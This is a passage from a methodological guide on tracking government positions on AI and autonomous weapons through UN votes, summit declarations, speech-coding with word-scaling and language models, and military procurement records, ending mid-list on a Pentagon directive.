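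General ideal points, estimated from votes on all subjects, have narrow uncertainty bands, but they don't measure a country's position on autonomous weapons. In December 2025 the United States and Russia, which sit towards opposite ends of the scale, both voted against the autonomous weapons resolution. A one-dimensional model can't explain why countries at opposite ends vote no while those in the middle vote yes. It would give the resolution a β near zero and treat the opposition as noise. A general ideal point is therefore useful background on a country, but a poor substitute for coding what it says about autonomous weapons.

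### The Russian draft of November 2026

The Second Committee's vote on AI governance, by contrast, probably fits the general scale quite well, so it is weaker evidence of governments' positions on AI than it appears to be.

РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's draft resolution on AI affirmed that the UN should convene governments on civilian AI and development. The draft also supported two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly committee approved it on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes, which cites the UN's press release. Fewer than half of the states taking part voted yes, but the draft passed because abstentions do not count as votes against.

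Press reports differ on the details. Век's *Российская резолюция об искусственном интеллекте одобрена во Втором комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. Russian media had reported the result by 06:31 Moscow time on 25 November, when it was still 24 November in New York. A coder should take the total and the date from the meeting record.

Read literally, the result says that 57 governments oppose a role for the UN in AI governance. The reasons that EconoTimes reports tell a different story:

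| State | Vote | Stated reason | What the reason concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches | Content |
| Ireland, for the European Union | No | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before talks there had begun | Procedure |
| Canada, for Australia and New Zealand too | No | Mainly procedural | Procedure |
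| United Kingdom | No | The vote itself showed that there was no consensus | Procedure |
| Zambia | Abstain | Poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the second global dialogue | Funding |
| Mexico | Yes | States should respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given to the panel and the dialogue | Procedure |
| Cuba | Yes | Developing countries need a meaningful role in making and governing AI | Content |

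Zambia's complaint implies that it wants to take part in the dialogue, so coding its abstention as doubt about UN governance would record the opposite of its position. Mexico voted yes but gave a warning similar to the European objection.

An earlier vote supports this reading. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, and the Associated Press reported that only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Both also voted against the Russian draft in November, as did Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland, which had not voted against the panel's members. For these four governments, the February vote is better evidence than the November one on the question "Does the government accept a UN role in AI governance?"

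Russia's authorship of the draft probably mattered, although none of the reported objections mentions it. In December 2025, 173 states voted for a resolution on transparency in outer space that Russia has long promoted. Ukraine was one of three states that voted against it, more likely because of its war with Russia than because it dislikes transparency. Russia's deputy envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, also saw the AI vote in terms of blocs. He said the supporters wanted a digital future free of dictates from certain countries and corporations, according to Алешин (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*. This is a sponsor's account of other governments' motives, and Mexico's speech does not support it.

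A recorded vote in the Second Committee is no longer enough to show that a text was unusually contentious. The committee decided 12 of the 13 texts approved at that meeting by recorded vote, including one on sand and dust storms that the United States opposed because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. The AI vote still stands out because it was close. The dust storms text, by comparison, passed by 179 to 3.

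### Summit declarations and the Paris Call

A government can sign a declaration or not, but it cannot vote against it, so a missing signature can mean refusal, indifference or the lack of an invitation. The table covers the AI summits, the REAIM summits on military AI, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Paris Call row is based on The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

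| Text | Who signed | Who notably did not | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries, including China and the United States | Israel | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States | No country that attended | – |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | None |
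| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | China | None |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60, including China and India | United Kingdom, United States | UK: too little clarity on global governance and too little on national security. US: no formal reason, but Vice President Vance warned there against excessive regulation |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | China, United States | Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies made some countries hesitate |
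| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80, including China, the UK and the US | – | – |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies | China, United States | None |

A coder who gave one point for each signature would conclude that the United States supported international cooperation on AI in 2023, rejected it in 2025 and supported it again in 2026. But at the New Delhi summit in 2026, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. It could still sign the declaration because the text consisted of general aims and voluntary initiatives. The speech is much better evidence of the administration's position than the signature, which is evidence only that the administration did not object to the text.

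Coding Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement as opposition to international rules would be a mistake. The government said it agreed with much of the statement, and it objected partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. It signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, and it had hosted the Bletchley summit 15 months earlier.

### What a costless signature shows

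In the ideal-point model, a declaration that nearly everyone signs has a β close to zero. Governments with quite different positions are about equally likely to sign it, so a signature is very little evidence of a government's position. A signature is informative when some governments would be reluctant to sign because doing so commits them to spending money, accepting inspections or giving up a weapon they want.

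By that standard, most of these texts are weak evidence. Even the Paris Call, which includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents, provides for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. Its list of signers might be short because governments found the commitments hard to accept, or equally because the French government approached few countries or had little time.

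The number of states that support a text on military AI depends partly on what they are asked to do. In December 2025, 167 states voted for the Assembly's resolution on the subject. Two months later, 35 signed the A Coruña declaration. Voting for the resolution meant supporting more talks, while signing the declaration meant endorsing principles for how a state's own forces should use AI, and fewer than half of the UN's members were at the summit to sign it. The lower number therefore does not mean that support for responsible military AI had collapsed. Co-sponsoring a resolution shows a level of commitment between voting for one and signing a declaration. The Netherlands counted 63 co-sponsors for the military AI text shortly before the committee vote, and a co-sponsor is probably a firmer supporter than a state that only votes for it.

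Signatures can also become outdated. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and more than 50 states endorsed it. In 2025, under a new president, the United States voted against the UN's military AI resolution. The rule of marking a position "unconfirmed" after a change of government should therefore also apply to signatures.

Each declaration needs at least four codes: signed, attended without signing, invited but stayed away, and not invited. "Not invited" is missing data for the same reason as an absence from a vote. The coder should record any reason the government gives beside the code, and count a signature towards a position on a question only if the text addresses that question. The New Delhi declaration does not address whether rules for autonomous weapons should be binding, so its more than 80 signatures are not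 evidence of positions on that question.

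## Reading positions by computer

Recorded votes on AI are too few to place a government precisely, but there are many speeches, including nearly 200 a year in the UN General Debate alone. A computer can process all of them, either by counting words or by applying a codebook as a human coder would. Word counts can describe a government's general outlook, but they rarely show its position on a defined question, such as whether it supports a treaty on autonomous weapons. Language models can code such positions, and recent ones agree with human coders about as often as the humans agree with one another. The main danger is that a model will code a government's reputation from its training data instead of the position in the text.

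### Scaling texts by their words

Laver, Benoit and Garry introduced Wordscores in 2003. The researcher picks reference texts with known positions, and the program works out which words are typical of each. Suppose one reference text comes from a government that wants a treaty and gets a score of +1, and another comes from a government that rejects one and gets −1. If F₊ and F₋ are a word's frequencies in the two texts, the word's score is

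S = (F₊ − F₋) / (F₊ + F₋)

| Word (invented figures) | Uses per 1,000 words, pro-treaty text | Uses per 1,000 words, anti-treaty text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| prohibition | 8 | 2 | +0.6 |
| existing | 2 | 6 | −0.5 |
| weapons | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A new text's score is the average score of its words. If a third government uses "prohibition" three times, "existing" once and "weapons" six times, it scores (3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 + 6 × 0) / 10 = 0.13. Raw scores tend to bunch near the middle because governments share most of their vocabulary. Researchers therefore usually stretch them, sometimes beyond −1 and +1.

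The method assumes that the reference texts differ mainly on the question of interest, and that other governments use the same words in the same way. The second assumption fails easily. If a delegate says there is "no need for a prohibition", the program moves that government's score towards the pro-treaty end, because it counts the word "prohibition" and ignores the grammar.

Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch published in 2008, needs no reference texts. It is the model that Lo, Proksch and Slapin later extended to measure how ambiguous a manifesto is. It treats the number of times word j appears in text i as a draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an expected value of

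λᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼ × ωᵢ)

- **ωᵢ** is the position of text i, which the researcher wants to know.
- **βⱼ** measures how sharply word j separates positions, much as the discrimination parameter does for a resolution in the ideal-point model.
- **ψⱼ** allows for some words being common everywhere.
- **αᵢ** allows for some texts being longer than others.

If a word has ψ = 1.39 and β = 0.7 in a text with α = 0, the word's expected count is about eight if the text's position is +1, four if it is 0 and two if it is −1. A computer searches for the values that make all the observed counts most likely. The researcher then has to work out what the scale measures and what each end represents.

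Wordfish assumes that one underlying dimension explains most of the differences in word use, and that this dimension is the one the researcher cares about. In speeches that cover many subjects, from fisheries to war, the main difference could easily be region or income. The program would still rank the governments, but the output would not show that the ranking reflected, for example, how much they talk about rising seas rather than their positions on AI.

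### The UN General Debate Corpus

Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data*, made such methods practical for the UN by collecting 7,314 General Debate speeches from 1970 to 2014. Speeches from before 1992 survived only as poor images of typewritten pages, which they converted with text-recognition software. They used the UN's official English versions of speeches given in other languages, and linked former states to their legal successors where they could. The *UN Speeches* archive of the United Nations General Debate Corpus now covers 1946 to the present.

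One argument for using speeches is that they escape some of the pressures on votes. The UN General Debate ends without a decision, so an aid donor or a voting bloc has less reason to lean on the speaker. A spokesperson for the German mission called the speeches "the most sovereign thing that a country does" at the UN. But the speeches are still strategic. The American president spoke harshly about Iran in 2012 and much more warmly in 2013, when the two governments were holding secret talks.

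As an illustration, Baturo and colleagues placed the 2014 speeches on a Wordscores scale with the United States at +1 and Russia at −1. They also used the speeches for the harder problem of predicting which countries had agreed not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. They added three measures of how countries' word use differed to an existing statistical study of those agreements, and one of the measures helped to predict who signed. Countries whose speeches put more weight on security and terrorism were more likely to sign.

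So speeches contain information about a government's priorities that can help explain its later choices. The exercise does not show how much of this a researcher could have learned from UN votes, and Baturo and colleagues left comparing speeches with votes to future work.

### Whether speeches match votes

Gurciullo and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Detecting Policy Preferences and Dynamics in the UN General Debate*, compared countries' speeches with their votes. They used a neural network to turn each speech into a list of 200 numbers, with similar lists for speeches that were similar in content and style. For each year, they ranked countries by how closely their speeches resembled the American one, and again by how often they voted with the United States. The correlation between the two rankings was close to zero in most years. It was slightly negative in the Gorbachev years, when countries whose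 speeches were more like the American one tended to vote with the United States slightly less often.

Gurciullo and Mikhaylov's measure of political texts captures what a speech is about and how it sounds, but not which side the speaker takes. Two speeches about the same war look similar on this measure even if one defends the war and the other condemns it. Their conclusion that political texts give no insight into UN voting therefore goes too far.

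Later work partly confirms the gap between speeches and votes. Hosli and Kantorowicz (2022), in *The European Union in the United Nations*, used Wordscores on the speeches of EU members from 1990 to 2018. After 2011 the positions in the speeches moved further apart, while ideal points estimated from votes stayed about as close together as they had been since 2000. EU diplomats hold many meetings to agree on votes but coordinate speeches much less.

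Some of the divergence may be an artefact, because the EU's own speech served as a reference text and its author changed in 2011, from the country holding the EU's rotating presidency to the president of the European Council. But the divergence also grew on two scales that did not use the EU speech, one from the United States to Russia and the other from the United States to China. On the Russian scale, it had returned to its earlier level by 2018.

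Yoel and Revolinsky (2026), in *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset*, found a much closer match by measuring stance directly. Their dataset holds about 17,700 remarks by American secretaries of state since 1997. A language model coded the stance towards each country mentioned as −1, 0 or +1. These codes correlated at 0.82 with how close each country's UN votes were to America's.

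| Study | What it measured in speeches | What it measured in votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurciullo and Mikhaylov | Similarity to the American speech | Share of votes matching America's | Correlation near zero |
| Hosli and Kantorowicz | Spread of EU members on Wordscores scales | Spread of EU members' ideal points | Speeches diverged after 2011; votes did not |
| Yoel and Revolinsky | American stance towards other countries | Distance between each country's ideal point and America's | Correlation of 0.82 |

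The high correlation concerns what the United States says about other countries, not what those countries say themselves, so it does not overturn the 2017 result. It still suggests that researchers should measure which side a speech takes as well as how similar it is to another speech.

Mahmood (2020), in a dissertation on UN diplomacy, treats a mismatch between speech and vote as a sign of hedging, and finds hedging more likely where one country is much more powerful than the other. A small state may vote with a powerful partner and say what it really thinks in its speech, or the other way round, and averaging the two would hide this.

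### Why word counts suit AI texts badly

Most governments have said little about AI, and their statements vary widely in form. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. They considered computational methods but decided that the collection was too small and too mixed in genre, length and language, so they read every document in full and coded it by hand.

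Their results support that decision. They rated Ethiopia's AI strategy medium to high on safety but its speeches low. A program that pooled the documents would have placed Ethiopia somewhere in between, which matches neither the strategy nor the speeches. Longer archives don't solve scarcity either, because the average General Debate speech fell from about 8,200 words in 1970 to about 1,450 in 2014, which leaves room for perhaps a paragraph on AI.

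Shared wording makes governments look more alike than they are. The 47 countries behind Brazil's updated joint statement share one text, so a word count gives them all the same score, including any that signed with reservations. Supporters and opponents of a treaty also use many of the same stock phrases, such as "international humanitarian law" and "human control".

Translation also adds noise. In the General Debate Corpus, differences in word choice partly reflect the habits of UN translators, though every speech goes through the same system. For CCW working papers, a researcher may have to arrange a translation or leave the paper out, as with the Spanish texts from Cuba and Venezuela. Translators can also change small words that a code may depend on, such as "could" and "should".

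The most serious problem is mistaking topic for position. A government that mentions autonomous weapons ten times cares about them more than one that mentions them once, but it may want a treaty or want to prevent one. Measuring emotional tone does not help much. Yoel and Revolinsky illustrate the difference between tone and stance with a sentence that condemns a warlord for blocking aid. Its tone is negative, but its stance toward the people who need the aid is supportive. An alarmed speech about autonomous weapons is also negative in tone, but the speaker may strongly support a treaty.

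Iluobe and Selvan decided against topic modelling and supervised classification, which learn their categories from many texts. A language model has already been trained on other text, so it can apply a codebook to a single document.

### Coding with a language model

A typical procedure has five steps:

1. **Codebook.** The prompt gives the question, the possible codes and the rule for each code, in the same words that human coders use.
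2. **Text.** The prompt includes one statement, with the country's name removed.
3. **Label.** The model returns one code from the list.
4. **Evidence.** The model copies out the passage that decided the code. A simple program checks that the passage really appears in the statement.
5. **Repeat runs.** The researcher runs the same prompt several times, ideally with more than one model, and records how often the code changes.

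For Canada's 2024 submission, a model that follows the codebook entry above should return "undeclared: addressed the question without answering it" and quote the passage about unclear gaps. If it returns "open" in two runs out of five, a person should reread the passage and the rule for "open". The study of oversight bodies in six countries suggests that a model can make the same mistake every time, so repeat runs measure consistency, not accuracy.

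A model can supply a quotation for each code and still answer the wrong question. In *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2024) had a customised version of ChatGPT code 63 UN documents on AI. It produced over 700 codes, each with a quotation. It coded the Secretary-General's statement that machines able to take lives without human involvement "should be prohibited by international law" as "Regulation of Autonomous Weapons", which names the topic but leaves out that he wants a ban. That suited a study of themes, but a tracker of government positions would need to put a defined question in the prompt.

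Researchers should also keep enough records for others to repeat the work, because companies update and withdraw their models. When Chupilkin asked models to vote on UN resolutions, he stored each answer with the model's identifier, the time, and digital fingerprints of the exact prompt and text. Most of his models supported most resolutions. A model that tends to support UN texts may also wrongly code a vague statement as supportive, though he did not test this.

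### How closely models match human coders

The broadest recent comparison is by Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 14 published political science studies, drew 100 texts from each, and coded them independently as the three human coders. Thirteen models applied the same codebooks. They ranged from Mistral 7B, released in 2024, to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, released in 2026. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was similar for models and people:

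| Tasks | Humans with one another | Models with humans, except Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks on which humans agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks on which humans agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The same texts were also difficult for both models and people. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched one human coder 89% of the time on average when the other two agreed about a text, and 66% when those two disagreed. Researchers can therefore use disagreement between models to find, with little effort, the statements that need a human reader.

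The three human coders are a fairly weak benchmark. They had no joint training or practice round, and their alpha exceeded the usual threshold of 0.80 on only one of the 14 tasks. It was 0.43 on the task closest to diplomacy, judging whether UN speeches present climate change as a security issue. A well-trained team would probably agree more. The study also measures agreement between coders rather than accuracy, so a misreading that models and people share counts as agreement.

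The wording of the codebook mattered more than most other choices. After Nakamura and colleagues clarified the definitions for one task and added rules for mixed cases, agreement between the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between several models and the humans reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. Telling a model to play the role of an expert made relatively little difference.

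Small changes to the prompt can still affect a finding. For most models, these changes altered more codes among the texts that human coders disagreed on than among the rest. In a tracker of government positions, those texts would be the vague statements, so a headline count of "supportive or open" states could depend on how the prompt is phrased. A researcher should write several reasonable versions of the prompt before seeing any results, run them all and publish the range of totals.

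### Testing whether models follow the codebook

A model can reach high agreement without applying the written rules. If the codebook defines "supports" narrowly, a model may use the word's everyday meaning instead, which gives the same answer in easy cases. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that labels for political events depend on fine-grained rules and not just on keywords, which makes these events a useful test.

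*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a simple check in which the researcher replaces the category names with meaningless labels, such as L001 and L002, and leaves the definitions unchanged. If the results change, the model was relying partly on the names. The paper cites earlier work by Halterman and Keith, which found that models may do this. The check seems especially worthwhile for "undeclared", which a model could easily treat as another word for "neutral".

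Errors can also come from the codebook. Tai and Li had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct sort news reports about political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. Its "government attack on civilians" labels were right 85% of the time, but it found only 46% of such attacks. Tai and Li advise reading five to ten texts for each common type of error and deciding which of four causes fits best: the model did not follow a clear rule, the rule was unclear, the human label was wrong, or the codebook did not settle the question. Only an unclear rule needs rewording. In both codebooks they studied, rewording unclear rules reduced the errors on new texts.

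Their other codebook sorts statements about EU summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or simply describes the outcome. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The gap shows how much a codebook can leave out. A model also has only the codebook, so it can apply what a tracker's staff have settled in conversation only if they write it down there.

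### Predicting votes is a different task

UNBench uses Security Council records from 1994 to 2024 to test whether models understand UN politics. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, gave models four tasks: choose a likely co-author for a draft resolution, predict how a given country will vote, predict whether the Council will adopt the draft, and write the speech a country would give afterwards. They tested older models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-7B and several versions of Llama.

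GPT-4o chose the right co-author 73% of the time from two candidates and 46% from five. Its vote predictions are harder to judge because 97.6% of all the votes in the data were in favour, so a program that always answered "in favour" would appear very accurate. Liang and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for yes, no and abstain. Always answering "in favour" scores 33% on this measure, and GPT-4o scored 68%. For predicting adoption, where guessing scores 50%, it scored 82%. The paper's main table swaps the 68% and 82% scores. This is almost certainly a labelling mistake, because the table's adoption column includes scores of exactly 33%, which a constant answer earns with three options but not with two.

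GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell to 53% on votes after October 2023, when its training data ended. This may be because the model had memorized some of the earlier votes, or because world politics changed. It also did worse on drafts by Western states (54%) than on drafts by others (69%).

Predicting votes well does not show that a model can code a speech. The model should use everything it knows about Russia to predict how Russia will vote, but it should use only the statement to code what a Russian statement says. The knowledge that helps it predict votes can lead it to code positions that the statement doesn't express.

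### When the model codes the reputation

The name of the state can bias a model's coding of a text, just as it can bias a human coder's. If a text is identified as China's, for example, a model may code it as ambiguous because of years of commentary on Chinese ambiguity, rather than because of the text itself. Models may be more prone to this bias than people are, because their training data probably includes press reports and published trackers that already state each government's position.

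Coding a government by its reputation would hide a change of policy, because reputations change more slowly than statements. In early 2025, a model making this error might have kept the United States close to its 2023 position.

The usual checks can miss a model's reliance on countries' reputations. Human coders know the same reputations, so they may agree with the model for the same bad reason. Votes have a similar weakness as a benchmark, because countries earn their reputations partly by voting. Some of the 0.82 correlation between American stance and UN votes could come from the model's prior information about America's allies rather than from a close reading of the speeches.

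Researchers can test whether country names affect the coding by having the model code each statement three times, with the real name, with the name masked and with another country's name. Suppose a model codes 35 of 100 vague statements as supportive when the names are masked, 41 when every statement carries New Zealand's name and 29 when every statement carries Russia's. The rest of the text is identical, so the gap of 12 between New Zealand and Russia must come from the names, apart from the usual variation between repeat runs.

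Masking a country takes more than deleting its name, because mentions of capitals, leaders, regional groups or earlier papers can also identify it, as can a familiar formula such as China's five characteristics. To test the masking, the researcher can have the model predict the country from the masked text. If the predictions are often correct, the masking has failed. A swapped name must also fit the text, since a statement about an Arctic border would be implausible from Kenya.

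UNBench contains perhaps the closest published test of how names affect a model's answers. Adding the names of a draft's authors raised GPT-4o's balanced accuracy slightly in predicting votes, from 67.7% to 68.4%, and more in predicting adoption, from 82.3% to 85.9%. This does not show how far a name would distort the coding of a speech, because names are legitimate evidence in a prediction task and every version of the prompt included the voting country's name.

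### Correcting machine labels with a hand-coded sample

A researcher can correct a total for the model's errors by hand-coding a random sample of the same texts. The rule is

corrected share = model's share in all texts + (human share − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a model codes 1,000 statements and finds support for a treaty in 400, or 40%. Two people then code a random 100 of them with the names masked and settle any disagreements. Their codes compare with the model's as follows:

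| | Humans: support | Humans: no support |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: support** | 33 | 9 |
| **Model: no support** | 2 | 56 |

In the sample, the model labelled 42 statements as supportive and the humans labelled 35, so the model was 7 points too high. The corrected share is 40 − 7 = 33%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The model's original estimate of 40% is just outside that range.

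The 100 hand-coded statements alone would give 35%, with a margin of about 9 points. The team would have to code about 190 statements to get the margin down to 6 points without the model. The model therefore saves roughly half the hand-coding in this example, even though it is wrong on 11% of the sample. A less accurate model would save less, but the corrected total would still be right on average.

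The correction works only if the hand-coded sample is random. Models make more errors on the statements they disagree about, so using those statements for the correction would distort it. Hand-coding them is still a good way to improve the codebook.

The correction also assumes that the human codes are right. When some statements have two defensible readings, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of a single figure. If 28% of statements are clearly supportive and 18% are ambiguous, support lies between 28% and 46%. They use disagreement between models to estimate how many texts are ambiguous, then apply the same correction to that estimate using a random hand-checked sample.

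Like the correction for human errors, this one fixes the total but not the list of countries, so a person still has to check every named supporter. It also misses errors that cancel out, for example if the model overstates New Zealand's support and understates Russia's. A team that wants to compare groups of countries therefore needs a large enough random sample from each group.

For a tracker with a few hundred statements, it is usually simpler for two people to read everything and use the model as a third coder. They can then reread the statements that the model coded differently. The correction is more useful for collections too large for a small team to read, such as the General Debate archive or several years of committee speeches.

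## Comparing what governments say with what they buy

Speeches, votes and signatures, however well coded, show what a government says but not what it does. Purchases are some evidence of its intentions, because they cost money and an army that has trained with a weapon rarely gives it up easily. But the records of 2025 and 2026 hardly ever show whether a human decides what the weapon attacks. Mainly for that reason, they seldom show that a government was insincere when it called for limits on autonomous weapons and then ordered attack drones, though critics tend to conclude that it was.

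### How purchases become data

A coder can draw on six kinds of record, and each leaves something open.

| Record | What a coder can enter | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | An army's own rules for using a weapon | Whether units follow them |
| Budget line | Money planned or approved for a programme | What the army ends up buying |
| Tender | A capability that an army asks firms to supply | Whether any firm delivered it |
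| Contract award | Supplier, date and often price | Whether the product worked and entered service |
| Export record | A weapon that one state delivered to another | Software that the buyer added later |
| Fielded system | A weapon that units hold or have used | Which mode they used it in |

Budget lines are easy to misread. Robotics Press' *Weekly Intelligence Roundup* (2026), a trade newsletter, puts the fiscal 2027 budget of the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at $54 billion, an increase of 24,000%, which implies only about $225 million the year before. The newsletter also describes the change as a consolidation, so some of the increase probably comes from moving existing programmes under a new heading.

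The Asia Society describes a loitering munition that the Chinese company Norinco exhibited abroad in early 2026. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. An exhibit at an arms fair is only an offer to sell, so a coder should wait for a delivery before recording an export.

For a study of positions, the most important field is the human's role in choosing and attacking targets. It is also the field most often missing from the records. When it is missing, the coder should enter "not stated" rather than guess from the word "autonomous" in a brochure. The coder should also record the date of the decision to buy, which may be years before delivery.

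### Chinese military contracts, step by step

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, has published one of the most detailed methods. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, studied notices from 2023 and 2024 in which the Chinese military announced who had won a contract. They built the dataset in six steps:

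1. They searched the notices for Chinese keywords, ranging from "target recognition" and "swarm" to "face-scan payment".
2. They applied longer lists of AI and non-AI keywords to the project titles.
3. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge each notice against a written definition of "AI-related".
4. They accepted the result if the keywords and the model agreed. A person decided the rest.
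5. They had the model extract the price, the winner and the other bidders, and checked a subset by hand.
6. They credited subsidiaries' contracts to parent organisations and sorted the main winners into three categories.

The keywords and the model work like two coders, with a person settling their disagreements. The account of the method doesn't include the rate of disagreement, which would have been a useful measure of reliability. The keywords and the model could also both wrongly count an ordinary purchase of servers as AI, because the second keyword list includes "server" and "data", and the definition covers hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI.

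The result was 2,857 notices, of which 2,090 gave a price. Those 2,090 were worth $535.5 million in total, or about $256,000 each on average. The total is tiny beside a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so the full years are not comparable, but the count for May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. That is an increase of 20%. The study gives 16%, which looks like an arithmetic error.

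McFaul and colleagues then sorted the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. Nontraditional vendors made up close to three-quarters of the 338 and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. State-owned enterprises and defence-affiliated institutes still took 11 of the top 15 places.

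A company enters the third category by not reporting something, so the rule resembles coding a government as neutral because it has not declared a position. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge this and say that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

The study shows who supplies the Chinese military much better than it shows China's position on autonomous weapons. The procurement notices it covers include logistics, virtual reality and language models as well as drones, and it has no category for who chooses the targets.

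Tenders come closer to showing what an army wants. In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 Chinese requests for proposals from the same two years. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. But they found no requests for major weapons systems, and could not tell whether the army had adopted anything it asked for. They sensibly declined to count requests by task, since some were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks, so the paper gives examples instead of totals.

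Other teams also cannot recode the requests, because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues give no references to individual ones. CSET did better with an earlier study, for which it released *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, covering 343 contracts from 2020.

Totals from different teams are hardly comparable. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), a report by the data company Datenna, flagged 1,617 tenders since 2020 from over 850,000 records, using just two keywords, "smart" and "intelligence". CSET used a longer list and a broader definition, and found more than five times as many in two years. Percentages also depend on which records are counted. CSET's earlier study reported that 1.9% of public Chinese military contracts in part of 2020 involved AI or autonomy. Those 343 contracts are only 0.5% of the 66,000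 records in the collection, so the 1.9% must refer to a smaller set of about 18,000.

### Public lists of weapons

Some researchers start from weapons instead of contracts. Besides tracking positions, Automated Decision Research follows existing and announced weapons with features that, according to Stop Killer Robots, "might be informative" for thinking about autonomy. This broad criterion suits a campaign that wants early warning, but a weapon's appearance on the list does not show that it attacks without human approval. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is more systematic but now dated.

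Lists like these leave out secret weapons, and usually can't show how many of each listed weapon a state owns or how its soldiers use them. Software is an even bigger gap, because a drone that needs an operator's approval today may not need it after an update, which may not appear in any purchase record. SIPRI's database of arms transfers also omits what an army buys at home, because it records only transfers of major weapons between countries.

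### Seven governments compared

The table below compares stated positions with purchases and deployments from 2025 and 2026. The Chinese entry draws on The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which describes a military parade, and Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* covers the American deployment. The Australian and German entries rely on official decisions. The evidence for India and Pakistan is weaker because it comes from what each country said about the other during their fighting in May 2025.

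| State | Stated position | Purchase or deployment | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Existing law is enough; voted against the December 2025 resolution | $54 billion budget for autonomous warfare, fiscal 2027; AI tools in the 2026 conflict with Iran | In Iran, humans made the final decisions, according to the military |
| Australia | Saw no need for a treaty (as of 2020) | A$1.7 billion for Ghost Shark uncrewed submarines, September 2025 | Not stated for attacks |
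| India | Voted against the 2023 resolution; neither opposed nor abstained in December 2025 | Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions, May 2025 | The Harop can home in on radar by itself or follow an operator; mode unknown |
| China | Would support a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" | Autonomous combat aircraft at a parade, September 2025; claimed swarm of 96 drones, 2026 | One person controls the swarm, which can reportedly also act alone |
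| Germany | Listed by the Lieber Institute as wanting a treaty; resisted being bound in November 2026 | Loitering munitions from Helsing and Stark, approved February 2026 | Helsing says that a human stays involved in critical decisions |
| Pakistan | Called for a ban | Turkish-made armed drones, May 2025 | An operator controls them, as far as is known |
| Costa Rica | Called for a ban in 2016 | None; it abolished its army in 1948 | – |

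The United States and Australia both doubt the need for a treaty and both buy the technology, so their purchases match their statements. A count of "hypocrites" based on gaps between words and purchases would never include them, because buying the technology only contradicts a government's position if it has called for limits. Costa Rica's purchases also match its statements, but this is weak evidence of restraint, since a country without an army gives up nothing by not buying the technology.

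The remaining three countries, China, Germany and Pakistan, have all called for or accepted the idea of a binding instrument and acquired systems that campaigners worry about. None of their entries documents a weapon that the government had promised to forgo.

### The American directive

The United States publishes its rules, so it is the easiest country in the table to check. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for Congress, summarises Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines autonomous weapons in the usual way and distinguishes two other kinds:

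- With a human-supervised weapon, an operator can watch and stop an attack.
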